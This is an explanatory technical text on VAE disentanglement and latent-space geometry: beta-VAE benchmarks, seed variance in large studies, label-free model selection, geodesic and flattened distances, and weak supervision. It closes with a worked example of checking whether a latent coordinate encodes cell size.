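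Higgins and colleagues compared beta-VAEs with ordinary VAEs on CelebA (β = 250), computer-drawn chairs (β = 5) and computer-drawn faces (β = 20). They also included two rival models, InfoGAN and DC-IGN. InfoGAN is a generative adversarial network trained so that some of its input variables can be recovered from the pictures it generates. DC-IGN is a semi-supervised autoencoder, so it receives some information about the factors during training.

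Changing one coordinate of the ordinary VAE altered both a chair's width and its leg style, while the beta-VAE had separate coordinates for width, leg style and rotation. On CelebA, the ordinary VAE mixed head direction with emotion and gender. The difference was smaller for the computer-drawn faces, where all the models separated lighting from elevation, although the ordinary VAE and DC-IGN did poorly at turning the head smoothly. InfoGAN sometimes isolated properties that the beta-VAE did not, such as sunglasses. All these comparisons rely on traversals judged by eye.

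The sprites were labelled, so the classifier score could be computed for them. It covered four factors (horizontal position, vertical position, scale and rotation), so guessing would give 25%.

| Code | Score |
|---|---|
| True factors | 100% |
| DC-IGN | 99.3% |
| Beta-VAE, β = 4 | 99.2% |
| Ten principal components | 84.9% |
| InfoGAN | 73.5% |
| Ordinary VAE | 61.6% |
| Raw pixels | 45.8% |
| Untrained VAE | 44.1% |
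| Independent component analysis | 42.0% |

The beta-VAE scored much higher than the ordinary VAE. Principal component analysis, a purely linear method, also scored much higher than the ordinary VAE and InfoGAN. But a score near 100% doesn't prove that each axis encodes one factor, since a code rotated by 30 degrees can score as high.

A second test measured how well a linear classifier could predict the value of each factor from the code. The beta-VAE averaged 43.0%, principal components 41.3% and the ordinary VAE 21.8%, hardly more than the 20.4% of an untrained VAE. Principal components were better than the beta-VAE for both positions but worse for rotation (6.0% against 20.4%). On this test, the beta-VAE therefore kept its advantage over the ordinary VAE but lost nearly all of its advantage over principal components.

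Higgins and colleagues propose choosing β with their score if some labels are available, and otherwise by inspecting traversals. On the sprites, the two methods gave similar values. Higgins and colleagues also describe the beta-VAE as robust to changes in architecture, training settings and data.

The way they calculated the scores makes that robustness hard to judge. They trained each model with ten seeds, scored every run three times, and discarded the lower half of each model's 30 scores because a few runs had diverged during training. The rule applied to every model, so it didn't single out the beta-VAE. But five of the ten beta-VAE runs could have failed completely without changing the reported 99.2%. Even without failures, if scores follow a normal distribution, dropping the lower half raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations and makes the spread look 40% smaller.

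The same work contains early evidence that the data matter. When Higgins and colleagues removed some of the sprites so that neighbouring factor values produced less similar pictures, the disentanglement score fell, even after they retuned the model. A subset that kept the fine steps between values but only about 55% of the pictures still gave a disentangled code, so having fewer pictures does not fully explain the drop. Many real data sets do not cover their factors as evenly or finely.

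### More than 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues carried out a much larger test in 2019. They compared six methods:

- the beta-VAE
- the version by Burgess and colleagues with a rising target for the KL term
- FactorVAE and β-TCVAE
- DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlations between posterior means
- DIP-VAE-II, which penalises correlations between posterior samples.

Each of the six methods had six strengths of regularisation. For the beta-VAE these were β = 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 16, where β = 1 is the ordinary VAE. Training every setting with 50 seeds on each of seven data sets produced 12,600 models. The data sets were dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB, Shapes3D and three harder versions of dSprites, with random colours, a noisy background or patches of Munch's painting *The Scream* behind the shapes. All the models used the same convolutional network with ten latent coordinates and were trained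 for 300,000 steps.

The ranges of scores overlapped heavily, and no method was consistently better than the others. On Cars3D, a good run with a poor setting could often beat a bad run with a good setting. Locatello and colleagues used linear regression to predict each disentanglement score from the settings. The choice of method alone explained 37% of the variance on average. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and they attribute the other 41% to the seed.

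These averages hide large differences between data sets. Averaging their published percentages over the six scores for each data set gives the following shares (rounding means that some rows do not add up to 100):

| Data set | Method | Strength | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| dSprites on *The Scream* | 63% | 14% | 24% |
| dSprites | 34% | 26% | 41% |
| Coloured dSprites | 33% | 31% | 36% |
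| Cars3D | 25% | 16% | 60% |
| Shapes3D | 20% | 36% | 44% |
| Noisy dSprites | 19% | 13% | 68% |

On SmallNORB and the *Scream* pictures, the choice of method affected results far more than the seed did. One weak method can account for much of the variance between methods, so this doesn't necessarily mean that any method was clearly the best. On the *Scream* pictures, for instance, the version with the rising KL target performed poorly.

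How much of the variance the method and the seed explain also depends on the choice of score. Averaged over the seven data sets, the method explained 40% of the variance in DCI disentanglement and the seed 27%. For SAP, the method explained 30% and the seed 51%.

### What "seeds matter more than the objective" means

The common summary of this experiment, that random seeds matter more than the training objective, is true on average, but only by 41% to 37%, and it is false for two of the seven data sets.

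"Objective" here means the choice among six closely related methods. The strength column covers the effect of β, so the result doesn't imply that raising β is useless. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* used the same trained models for dSprites and Shapes3D. It reports that ordinary VAEs scored low and that more beta-VAE runs scored highly as β increased. A higher β can therefore improve the odds of a good run, but it doesn't guarantee one.

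The shares of variance also depend on what Locatello and colleagues chose to vary. Had they included values of β so high that most coordinates collapse, the share explained by strength would have grown even if the spread between seeds had stayed the same. A share doesn't measure how large the differences are. On Cars3D, method and strength together explained only 4% of the variance in the Higgins classifier score, but if almost every model had nearly the same score there, the other 96% would matter little in practice. Part of the variance they attribute to the seed may come from the scoring itself, since the scores rely on random samples of pictures.

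Variation between seeds can hide the average effect of a setting when each setting is trained only once. Suppose a score has a standard deviation of 0.10 across all the models for a data set, and seeds account for 41% of the variance. The standard deviation between runs with the same settings is then 0.064, and two such runs differ by about 0.07 on average. One run per setting therefore can't reliably show that one setting is 0.05 better than another. Fifty runs per setting can, because the standard error of each mean is only 0.009.

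The experiment has other limits, most of which Locatello and colleagues list. It covers only images, mostly synthetic, with a few independent factors that take all their values equally often. They didn't vary the network, the number of latent coordinates, the optimiser or the batch size, and a different architecture might make runs more or less consistent. They fixed the strengths in advance to keep the comparison fair, so a method might do better outside its preset range. All the scores require labels and treat one list of factors as correct. This is a particular problem for properties such as colour, which have several reasonable sets of coordinates.

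These limits do not justify training one model and treating its axes as a property of the data. They do mean that the 41% cannot be assumed to hold for other cases, such as a VAE for patient records.

### Choosing a setting without labels

If good settings carried over from one data set to another, one could tune β on dSprites, where the factors are known, and reuse it elsewhere. Locatello and colleagues tested this in 10,000 trials. In each, they picked a score, a data set and a seed at random, and found the method and strength with the highest score. They then took an already trained model with that setting and another seed, and compared it with a model chosen at random. The table shows how often the tuned setting did at least as well.

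| Where the tuned setting was tested | At least as good as a random choice |
|---|---|
| Same data set, same score | 80.7% |
| Same data set, different score | 62.6% |
| Different data set, same score | 59.3% |
| Different data set, different score | 54.9% |

Choosing settings at random would succeed about half the time. Settings chosen using one seed succeeded with another 80.7% of the time, so settings do matter. Most of the benefit disappeared on a different data set. Settings transferred consistently only between dSprites and its coloured version, which show the same shapes with the same factors.

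Locatello and colleagues also compared the disentanglement scores with four quantities that need no labels: the reconstruction error, the KL term, the ELBO and the total correlation of the codes. They found some correlations, but no pattern that held across data sets. A low reconstruction error or a high ELBO is therefore not a reliable sign that the axes are meaningful.

### Correlated means and learning from few examples

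The large experiment also tested two expected benefits of stronger regularisation. One was that the coordinates would become independent, which was generally true of posterior samples but not of posterior means. As regularisation increased, the total correlation of the means rose substantially for the beta-VAE and β-TCVAE, and less for FactorVAE. It stayed low for DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlations between the means. Raising β to get uncorrelated axes on a plot may therefore make them more correlated.

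Researchers also expected disentangled codes to make later learning easier. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to recover the true factors from each model's codes. They measured sample efficiency by dividing the accuracy with 100 labelled examples by the accuracy with 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably go with higher efficiency. The clearest exception was Shapes3D, where codes with a higher MIG or DCI disentanglement did better when the classifier used decision trees.

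This ratio can be high even when accuracy is low. A code that allows 30% accuracy after 100 examples and 32% after 10,000 has an efficiency of 0.94, while a much more useful code that goes from 60% to 90% has an efficiency of 0.67. Some of the models with the rising KL target had high efficiency for this reason. On dSprites, better-disentangled codes were associated with higher accuracy, but possibly because they retained more information about the factors. Locatello and colleagues also warn that few of their models were well disentangled, so models trained with labels might give a different result.

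### Agreement between runs as a substitute for labels

The variation between seeds may help identify good runs. Rolínek and colleagues argue that VAE training favours particular axes. If so, runs that find those axes should agree with each other, while runs that mix the factors can each mix them differently. Duan and colleagues use this reasoning to rank runs in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*.

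The method works as follows:

1. Train several models with the same settings and different seeds.
2. Encode the same pictures with two of the models, and measure how strongly each coordinate of one is related to each coordinate of the other, ignoring the sign.
3. For every active coordinate, find its strongest partner in the other model. Square the strength of that relation and divide it by the sum of the coordinate's relations with all the other model's coordinates.
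4. Average these values over the active coordinates of both models.
5. Repeat this with other partners and take the median as the model's score.

If two models each have one coordinate for size and one for position, the score is 1, even if the coordinates are in a different order or run in opposite directions. If one model's axes are rotated by 45 degrees, every correlation is 0.71 and the score falls to 0.71²/(0.71 + 0.71), or about 0.35.

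Duan and colleagues applied this to 5,400 models, which covered the six methods at six strengths, with 50 seeds each, on dSprites, Shapes3D and a set of car pictures. On the two sets with full labels, the rank correlation between their score and four labelled scores averaged 0.54, rising to 0.60 when they also compared models across settings. The labelled scores correlated with each other at 0.67 on average, so the label-free ranking agreed with them almost as well as they did with each other. Its correlation with MIG ranged from 0.37 to 0.81, depending on the method, the data set and the version of the ranking.

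The label-free score can be used with fewer than 50 seeds. For beta-VAEs on dSprites, its correlation with the Higgins classifier score was 0.51 when each model was compared with five others and 0.61 when each was compared with 45. In one pair of models with similar FactorVAE scores (0.77 and 0.75), the label-free scores were 0.44 and 0.61, and the traversals of the model with the higher label-free score looked clearly cleaner. The label-free ranking also had a correlation of 0.56 with how quickly a reinforcement-learning agent learned a task from the codes. This is some evidence of a practical benefit, which the sample-efficiency test did not show.

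These results weaken the claim that labels are necessary to recognise a good run, but they don't contradict the theorem about unlabelled data, because the ranking detects axes that recur across models, whether or not they match the factors. Two models whose axes are both rotated by the same 45 degrees also get a score of 1, and so can two that share the mixed axes of the blurred-spot example.

Duan and colleagues describe two further problems. A model's score depends on the models it is compared with, so one good run among 49 bad ones with the same settings will score poorly. They therefore recommend comparing models across all settings when choosing an individual run. The ranking also doesn't penalise missing factors. A model that cleanly separates three factors out of five can outrank one that represents all five less cleanly, so choosing β this way may favour values high enough to drop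 factors. They therefore suggest checking the number of active coordinates as well as the score.

### Averaging runs on real data

Most real data sets have no list of true factors, so averaging several runs is another way to deal with unstable axes. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026) do this for tabular data as well as images in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*. Their model, bfVAE, combines FactorVAE's penalty with a target for the KL term. They trained most models ten times and the CelebA models five times.

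For each run, they change one latent coordinate at a time and record how much every observed feature varies, such as the alcohol content of a wine or the brightness of a pixel. Because the same coordinate can have a different number in each run, they must match coordinates before averaging. They use the run with the most active coordinates as a reference and pair its coordinates with coordinates in every other run that affect similar features, starting with the closest match.

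From the averaged results they calculate an index between 0 and 1 that needs no labels. For two coordinates that affect feature i by amounts aᵢ and bᵢ, its main ingredient is

Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ| / Σᵢ (aᵢ + bᵢ).

This factor of the index is 1 if the coordinates affect entirely different features and 0 if they affect the same features equally. Two other factors lower the index, one if many features depend on no coordinate and the other if one coordinate dominates.

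The index suits tables in which each underlying cause affects its own group of columns better than it suits pictures. In dSprites, horizontal and vertical position can change almost the same pixels when averaged over all pictures, so even a perfect code with one coordinate for each would have a low index. Lang and colleagues report a consistent monotonic relationship between the index and labelled scores on two artificial tables, but their figures only partly support this. On the smaller table, the beta-VAE had the lowest index of six models (0.41, using the version of the index for known factors) but the third-highest FactorVAE score (0.89).

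On real data, the results for the beta-VAE depended strongly on the data set:

| Data | bfVAE | Beta-VAE | Ordinary VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football match statistics | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Gene activity in tumours | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| MNIST | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| CelebA | 0.12 | 0 | 0.03 |

The beta-VAE had the highest index of all six models on the football data and the lowest on CelebA, where it had only one active coordinate and nearly twice the reconstruction error of the ordinary VAE. Its KL penalty was probably too strong for the CelebA images. The football result is fragile because the training set had only 102 records. When Lang and colleagues instead used a regression to measure the link between coordinates and features, bfVAE scored higher than the beta-VAE on the football data (0.46 against 0.40).

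Some of the averaged coordinates are easy to interpret. For white wine, one was associated with fixed acidity, citric acid and pH, and another with density, alcohol, residual sugar and total sulphur dioxide. But an average doesn't show how often a pattern recurred. An average association of 0.5 could come from ten runs at 0.5, or from five runs at 1 and five at 0. The index doesn't show variation between runs either, because it is calculated once, from the averaged results. Reporting how many of the ten runs contained a matching coordinate would show more directly how consistent a pattern was.

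### Reporting one run out of ten

Selective reporting of seeds continued after the early papers. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (Shi, 2026) adds a term to the VAE objective that encourages each coordinate to take a wide range of values. In the main comparison on dSprites, the FactorVAE score was 0.891 with the new term and 0.847 for a beta-VAE with β = 4.

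Shi trained every model with ten seeds but reported results from only one seed for the ordinary VAE and its variants, and one for the beta-VAE and its variants. Each was the seed with the lowest reconstruction error. Shi calls this a best-case protocol and lists it as a limitation, noting that the tables don't support conclusions about expected performance or statistical significance.

Choosing the run by reconstruction error distorts the disentanglement comparison less than choosing it by disentanglement score would have. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.10 in the earlier example. But the result still comes from a single run, and the difference of 0.044 is smaller than the typical gap between two seeds in that example. The Higgins classifier score moved in the opposite direction, falling from 0.508 to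 0.486.

Picking the seed by lowest error is more of a problem for the reported 38% reduction in reconstruction error, from 31.2 for the ordinary VAE to 19.5 with the new term. The model with the lowest error in that group used the new term, so the selection may have favoured the new term over the baseline.

Scores also carry over poorly between studies. On dSprites with β = 4 and ten latent coordinates, Higgins and colleagues reported 99.2% on their classifier score, while Shi obtained 0.508 with a version of the same score. Shi's ordinary VAE scored higher, at 0.573, whereas in the original study the β-VAE did better. This isn't a clean failure to replicate, because the networks, the number of labelled factors and the details of the scoring differ, and Shi's two results come from different seeds. Shi had already trained models with all ten seeds, so could have reported their average and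 spread without further training.

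## What makes a reading of the latent space more reliable

Distances and axes in the latent space are unreliable for different reasons, so they need different remedies. One remedy for distances is to measure them differently, without changing the trained model.

### Geodesic distances across equivalent models

*Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*, by Syrota and colleagues (2025), considers two models that generate exactly the same distribution of data. Under the assumptions given below, their decoders f_a and f_b trace out the same surface in data space. The two latent spaces are then like two maps of one country in different projections. To translate a code from the first map to the second, decode it with f_a and find the code from which f_b produces the same output:

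A(z) = f_b⁻¹(f_a(z)).

This translation maps a path γ in the first latent space to the path A(γ) in the second. Decoding the second path gives f_b(f_b⁻¹(f_a(γ))) = f_a(γ), so both paths decode to the same curve in data space and have the same decoded length. This holds for every path, including the shortest, so the two models give the same geodesic distances. They also give the same angles, areas and volumes if these are also computed from the pullback metric.

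The paper tube from earlier shows the difference. Suppose one model labels positions around the tube with u and another labels them with w, where u = eʷ, and take three data points at u = 1, 2 and 4. In the first model, the gaps between neighbours are 1 and 2. In the second, the codes are 0, 0.69 and 1.39, so the middle point seems equally far from the other two. The pullback metric gives gaps of e^0.69 − e⁰ = 1 and e^1.39 − e^0.69 = 2 in the second model, the same as in the first.

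Straight-line latent distances can be identifiable only if the surface is flat. For them to match distances along the surface up to a constant factor, the pullback metric must be the same everywhere, and a surface with a constant metric has no curvature. Flatness alone isn't enough, because the w labels misrepresent the tube even though it is flat.

The theorem needs four assumptions about the decoders:

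- The latent space is compact, which one can arrange by considering only a bounded region of codes.
- The decoder is injective, so different codes never give the same output.
- The decoder's Jacobian has full rank, so every small latent step changes the output.
- All the decoders under comparison trace out the same surface.

An ordinary VAE can violate the second assumption. If its decoder produces the same picture from the codes −2 and 2, the geodesic between those codes can still have a positive length. Another model of the same data might use one code for that picture and give a distance of zero. The fourth assumption holds only approximately, because two training runs never fit the data in exactly the same way.

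A distance can be identifiable without being useful. Syrota and colleagues give the example of a distance of 0 between a code and itself and 1 between any two different codes. This distance is the same in every model, but it doesn't help find similar items. Geodesic distance is more informative, but it is only as good as the chosen measure of change in the output.

### Thirty retrained models

To test whether geodesic distances are more stable in practice, Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models with different seeds and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test pictures in each. For each pair, they calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the 30 distances divided by their mean. For example, distances of 8, 10 and 12 have a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 2 and a coefficient of 0.2. The coefficient has no units, so it can be used to compare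 latent distances with decoded ones.

The first set of models met all the assumptions. They had two latent coordinates, were trained on three classes of MNIST digits, and used a type of invertible network that guarantees an injective decoder. The second set consisted of ordinary convolutional VAEs with 64 latent coordinates, trained on CelebA. Syrota and colleagues checked that the Jacobians of these decoders had full rank, but did not require the decoders to be injective.

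In both experiments, the coefficients for geodesic distance had a lower mean and a narrower spread. The t-statistics for the difference were −8.64 on MNIST and −22.33 on CelebA. Syrota and colleagues made the unusual choice of "geodesic distances vary less" as the null hypothesis, and report a p-value of 1.00. A high p-value doesn't confirm a null hypothesis, but with 100 pairs, t-statistics this large would be very strong evidence in the usual version of the test.

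It is less clear how much of the stability comes from the geometry. To measure a path, the program compared successive points using decoders drawn at random from each model's ensemble of eight, which lengthens paths through regions where the decoders disagree. This discourages paths from leaving the data, much as the variance wall did in earlier work. But using eight decoders may also average out some of the differences between training runs, which it can't do for straight-line latent distances. Disagreement between decoders could also lower the coefficient by increasing all the distances. If it added 10 to each of the three distances above, their standard deviation would still be 2, but the coefficient would fall to 0.1.

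The coefficient measures only repeatability. The trivial distance, which is 0 between identical points and 1 between any others, would get a perfect coefficient of 0, so a fuller test would also check that the stable distances distinguish similar pairs from dissimilar ones.

On CelebA, the example pictures along the geodesic and the straight line looked almost the same, although the two distances differed clearly in stability. This can happen because the length of a straight latent line depends on how far apart a particular model places the codes, even if the decoded pictures barely depend on the model. Where the two paths look alike, it may be enough to decode points along the straight line and add up the changes between successive pictures. This gives a decoded length without a search for the shortest path, though the experiment did not test it.

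### The cost of computing geodesics

Syrota and colleagues describe each geodesic as a straight line plus a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, and adjust the curve to minimise the energy of the decoded path. Finding one geodesic this way is manageable, but finding one for every pair of 1,000 items would take 499,500 searches.

A faster method searches only a network of known codes. In *Fast Approximate Geodesics for Deep Generative Models*, Chen, Ferroni and colleagues (2018) encoded 2,000 pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST and connected each code to its 20 nearest neighbours. They computed the decoded length of every connection once, then used A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, to find the shortest route between any two codes. A search took 0.018 seconds on average, so all 499,500 pairs would take about two and a half hours. The search time depends on the number of codes in the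 network, not the number of latent coordinates.

The routes pass through codes of real data, which helps keep them out of empty regions. But a route restricted to the network can't be shorter than the true geodesic, and it may be noticeably longer where the network has few codes.

### Training the decoder to preserve distances

One can also train the model so that straight-line latent distances are approximately right. Chen, Klushyn and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Flat Latent Manifolds with VAEs*, add a penalty to the loss,

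η E‖G(z) − c² I‖²,

where G is the pullback metric, I is the identity matrix, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The number c² is the average of the diagonal entries of G, so the penalty doesn't favour a particular overall stretch. It asks only that the stretch be equal in every direction and at every code. If G had diagonal entries 9 and 0.25 everywhere, as in an earlier example, c² would be 4.625 and the penalty would be about 38η. With 4.625 in both places it would be zero.

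Chen and colleagues' stretch penalty also applies between the codes of data points, unlike the one implicit in a beta-VAE. They compute it at random points on the line through two encoded items, including points slightly beyond either item. When they left this step out, the regions of latent space between different human movements remained strongly stretched.

Replacing the standard Gaussian prior with one that the model learns allows gaps in the data to remain gaps in latent space.

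The table compares straight lines with geodesics for 100 random pairs in models with two latent coordinates. "Unflattened" means the same model with its learned prior but without the penalty.

| Data | Extra decoded length of the straight line, unflattened | Extra decoded length, flattened |
|---|---|---|
| Human movement | 23% | 2% |
| MNIST | 13% | 1% |

The penalty also changed how much latent area each movement covered. Without it, walking covered more than jogging, which appeared less often in the data. Adding the penalty reversed this, which fits jogging's wider range of movement. Distances in the flattened model thus depended more on how much the body moved and less on how often each movement appeared in the data.

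With five latent coordinates, the straight line's latent length was 59% of the geodesic's with the penalty and 47% without it. With two coordinates, the figures were 93% and 82%. The lower ratios with five coordinates may be partly due to the measurement, because the geodesics were again routes through a network of codes, which zigzag more when the codes are sparse. Chen and colleagues note that the ratio also depends on a setting of the route search.

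A practical test used latent codes to recognise people in videos after they had passed behind someone else. A tracker that ignored appearance mixed up identities 1,486 times. Adding codes from an unflattened VAE reduced this to 693, and codes from a flattened one reduced it to 598, close to the 585 made by a tracker trained with labels. Most of the gain came from adding latent codes, but flattening cut the remaining errors by 14%. It hardly changed overall tracking accuracy (59.1% against 59.0%).

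Flattening conflicts with accurate reconstruction when the data lie on a curved surface. On a sphere of radius 1, the equator is 6.28 long and lies 1.57 from the pole, measured along the surface. A circle of radius 1.57 on a flat sheet has a circumference of 9.87. A decoder that preserved distances exactly therefore could not reproduce even half the sphere, and a softer penalty makes the model trade accurate reconstruction against accurate distances. Syrota and colleagues describe this as a choice between flat decoders that need little computation and curved ones that need much more.

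Flattening can also make the axes harder to interpret. It removes the differences in stretch that help align the axes of an ordinary beta-VAE, so a model with reliable distances may still have arbitrary axes.

### A few labels

Reliable axes usually require more information about the factors. *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues, 2019) tested how much is enough by training more than 52,000 models on dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D, each with either 100 or 1,000 labelled pictures. A hundred labelled pictures make up 0.01% of dSprites and 0.5% of Cars3D.

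They first used the labels only to choose among models trained without them. Each group contained 36 models, one for each combination of six regularisation strengths and six random seeds. With 100 labelled pictures, MIG and DCI disentanglement already ranked the dSprites models in much the same order as most scores computed from 10,000 pictures. SAP was less reliable with so few labels because it has to train a classifier for every pair of coordinate and factor. Cars3D, for example, has 183 types of car, so 100 labelled pictures can't include them all.

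The labels can also be used in the training objective. Locatello and colleagues assigned one coordinate to each factor and added a loss that pushes the coordinate's posterior mean towards the labelled value. They kept a tenth of the labels to choose the best model. They picked a disentanglement score and a data set at random and recorded which approach did best. The table shows how often training with the labels beat using them only to select a model.

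| 100 labelled pictures | Training with labels did better |
|---|---|
| Exact labels | 70.5% |
| A tenth of the values replaced at random | 67.5% |
| Values grouped into at most five bins | 64.8% |
| Only two factors labelled | 50.0% |

With 1,000 pictures, the last figure rose to 62.6%. These percentages count wins and don't show how large the improvement was. They suggest that someone with little time should label all the relevant properties roughly instead of two precisely, as Locatello and colleagues also recommend. The unlabelled pictures still mattered, since an encoder trained on the labels alone did worse on SmallNORB.

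When a model is trained with labels, the intended meaning of an axis is chosen before training. If the loss trains coordinate 3 to represent size, one only has to check how well it does so. Equal changes in size can still correspond to unequal distances along the axis, because the loss compares the label, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with a logistic function of the coordinate. A coordinate that matched the labels exactly would move by 0.85 as the scaled size rose from 0.5 to 0.7, and by 1.35 from 0.7 to 0.9.

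When labels cover only some properties, the coordinates trained without labels still have to be interpreted in the usual way. BehaveNet's *PS-VAE hyperparameter search guide* covers this case for a VAE that analyses videos of behaviour. For the unlabelled coordinates, it recommends starting from the β that gives the lowest average correlation between them, refitting with several seeds, and choosing the model whose traversals look most interpretable. This is a reasonable way to find a promising model, but anyone who chooses a model because changing one coordinate seems to move only the jaw needs other evidence that it does.

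### Pairs of pictures that share some factors

Pairs of pictures can provide similar information without labels. In two neighbouring video frames, for example, a robot arm may have moved while the lighting stayed the same. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) assume that the two pictures in each pair share some factors, but don't tell the model which ones or how many.

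Their theorem shows that such pairs can determine each factor, up to order and a rescaling of each coordinate, if the number of changed factors is known, the factors are independent and continuous, and the decoder is smooth and invertible. Comparing two pairs must also be enough to single out any factor. For example, if one pair shares size and colour and another shares size and position, only size is common to both. But if size and position always change together, as when an object approaches a camera, no comparison can separate them.

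The training method adds one step to a beta-VAE:

1. Encode both pictures, and for each coordinate compute the KL divergence between the two posteriors.
2. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest divergence.
3. Treat the coordinates below the threshold as shared, and give both pictures the same averaged posterior there.
4. Decode both pictures and apply the usual loss.

If the divergences are 0.1, 0.3, 6.0 and 0.2, the threshold is 3.05, so only the third coordinate can differ between the two pictures. The model must then use that coordinate to describe whatever changed. A code that spreads the change over several coordinates loses information when the method averages them.

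Locatello and colleagues compared 6,000 models trained on pairs of pictures with 9,000 unsupervised models trained on single pictures, using five data sets that included photographs from MPI3D. The pair-trained models that had to infer what each pair shared consistently had higher disentanglement scores than the unsupervised models. They remained competitive even when the unsupervised models were selected using full labels. The pair-trained models could be selected without labels, because a low reconstruction loss was a useful guide. Results were better when fewer factors changed within a pair.

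In most cases β = 1 worked best. Once the pairs supplied information about the axes, a heavier KL term was usually unnecessary.

Wrong information about the pairs can hurt performance. Some of the models learned which factor had changed, and this generally helped on MPI3D when only that factor had changed. When other factors had changed too, performance fell, because those models assumed that everything else was the same. The pairs in these experiments came from data sets with known factors, so the programmers could guarantee that some factor stayed fixed, but there is no such guarantee with real video.

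Other kinds of comparison may be easier to collect. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) analyses when three kinds of information guarantee disentanglement: labels for some factors, pairs matched on a factor, and pairs ranked by a factor. For a size axis, ranking would mean asking people which of two objects is larger.

### Peptides and radio galaxies

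Scientific data rarely come with a list of factors, but experiments can test predictions made from a latent space. In *PepCompass*, Możejko, Bielecki and colleagues (2026) did this for antimicrobial peptides, short chains of amino acids that act against bacteria. There are more than 3.3 × 10³² possible chains of up to 25 amino acids, so a laboratory can test only a tiny fraction of them.

The decoder gives a probability for each amino acid at each position. Možejko and colleagues found that in two existing peptide models, the rank of the decoder's Jacobian was lower than the number of latent coordinates, so some latent steps had no first-order effect on the peptide. They therefore searched only in directions where the decoder responded strongly enough. They also translated these directions into mutations by looking at which probabilities changed most. For example, in the short chain glycine-threonine-proline,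 one direction corresponded to replacing threonine with lysine, and another to replacing proline with cysteine. This gives a latent direction a concrete meaning at one code, though it may not mean the same elsewhere.

To search more widely, they connected two known peptides with paths that were short after decoding and passed through regions of high predicted activity. The paths yielded four new peptides, all active in laboratory tests. A local search around these four produced 25 more, all highly active, including against bacteria resistant to several drugs.

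These tests are much stronger evidence than a plausible traversal, because the bacteria's response doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the model. They support the search method as a whole, but they don't test the meaning of any single axis. They also don't show how much the decoder's geometry contributed, because the search used predictions of antimicrobial activity as well.

By contrast, Alphonse and Scaife relied on traversals to name the coordinates of their radio-galaxy VAE. They compared the measured angular size of each source with the latent space of a second network, trained partly on the VAE's reconstructions, and found a smooth gradient from compact to extended sources. The same measurements could also test the VAE coordinate that seems to control the separation of the lobes.

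### Checking the claim that "latent 3 is size"

Suppose a researcher has trained a beta-VAE with ten coordinates on microscope pictures of cells, and a traversal of coordinate 3 shows a cell growing. The researcher measures the diameter and brightness of 200 cells that were not in the training data. The numbers below are invented to show how to interpret each result.

1. **Does the coordinate follow size?** Across the 200 cells, the posterior mean of coordinate 3 has a correlation of 0.93 with diameter. It also has a correlation of 0.42 with brightness, which looks like a problem. But larger cells in this sample tend to be brighter, with a correlation of 0.45, and a coordinate that followed only size would be expected to have a correlation of 0.93 × 0.45 = 0.42 with brightness. As a further check, the correlation with brightness should almost vanish among cells of nearly equal diameter.

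2. **Is size stored anywhere else?** A regression on coordinate 3 alone explains 86% of the variance in diameter, and one on all ten coordinates explains 88%. Without coordinate 3 the other nine explain 20%, about as much as brightness alone would (0.45² = 0.20). If they explained 80%, the model would be storing size twice, and holding coordinate 3 fixed would not hold size fixed. A more flexible method, such as decision trees, should confirm the result, because a linear regression can miss size information.

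3. **Does changing the coordinate change only size?** The researcher encodes 50 cells, moves coordinate 3 within the range that real cells cover, decodes the results and measures them with the same program. The diameter should grow from nearly every starting point while brightness, shape and position stay almost constant. Moving each of the other nine coordinates should leave the diameter almost unchanged. Coordinate 4 in the model that Leeb and colleagues examined, which predicted scale without controlling it, would fail this test.

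4. **Does the encoder recognise the change?** The researcher encodes the altered pictures again. If coordinate 3 was moved from 0 to 1.5, it should come back close to 1.5, and the others should stay near their old values. If coordinate 7 also shifts, and changing coordinate 7 shifts coordinate 3 in return, Leeb and colleagues suggest treating the two as one variable.

5. **Do equal steps mean equal changes in size?** Suppose cells with codes near 0, 1 and 2 have average diameters of 10, 12 and 18 micrometres. The coordinate then ranks cells correctly, but one unit means 2 micrometres in one place and 6 in another. Before averaging values or using them in a regression, the researcher should convert them to micrometres with a curve fitted to the measured cells. The curve should not come from decoded pictures, because a beta-VAE pulls its reconstructions towards the average. Geodesic distance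 would not solve this problem either, since it measures the change in pixels and not in diameter.

6. **Does the result recur?** The researcher trains ten models with different seeds and repeats the first five steps, with pass marks fixed in advance. Size may have another number in each model, so 100 of the measured cells serve to find the best coordinate and the other 100 to test it. Suppose seven models pass and three split size between two coordinates. With only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is wide, from 35% to 93%.

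With these results, the researcher could write that coordinate 3 of this model represents cell diameter on an uneven scale, and that seven of ten training runs produced such a coordinate. To credit β with this result, the researcher would also have to train ten models at β = 1 and count how many produce such a coordinate.
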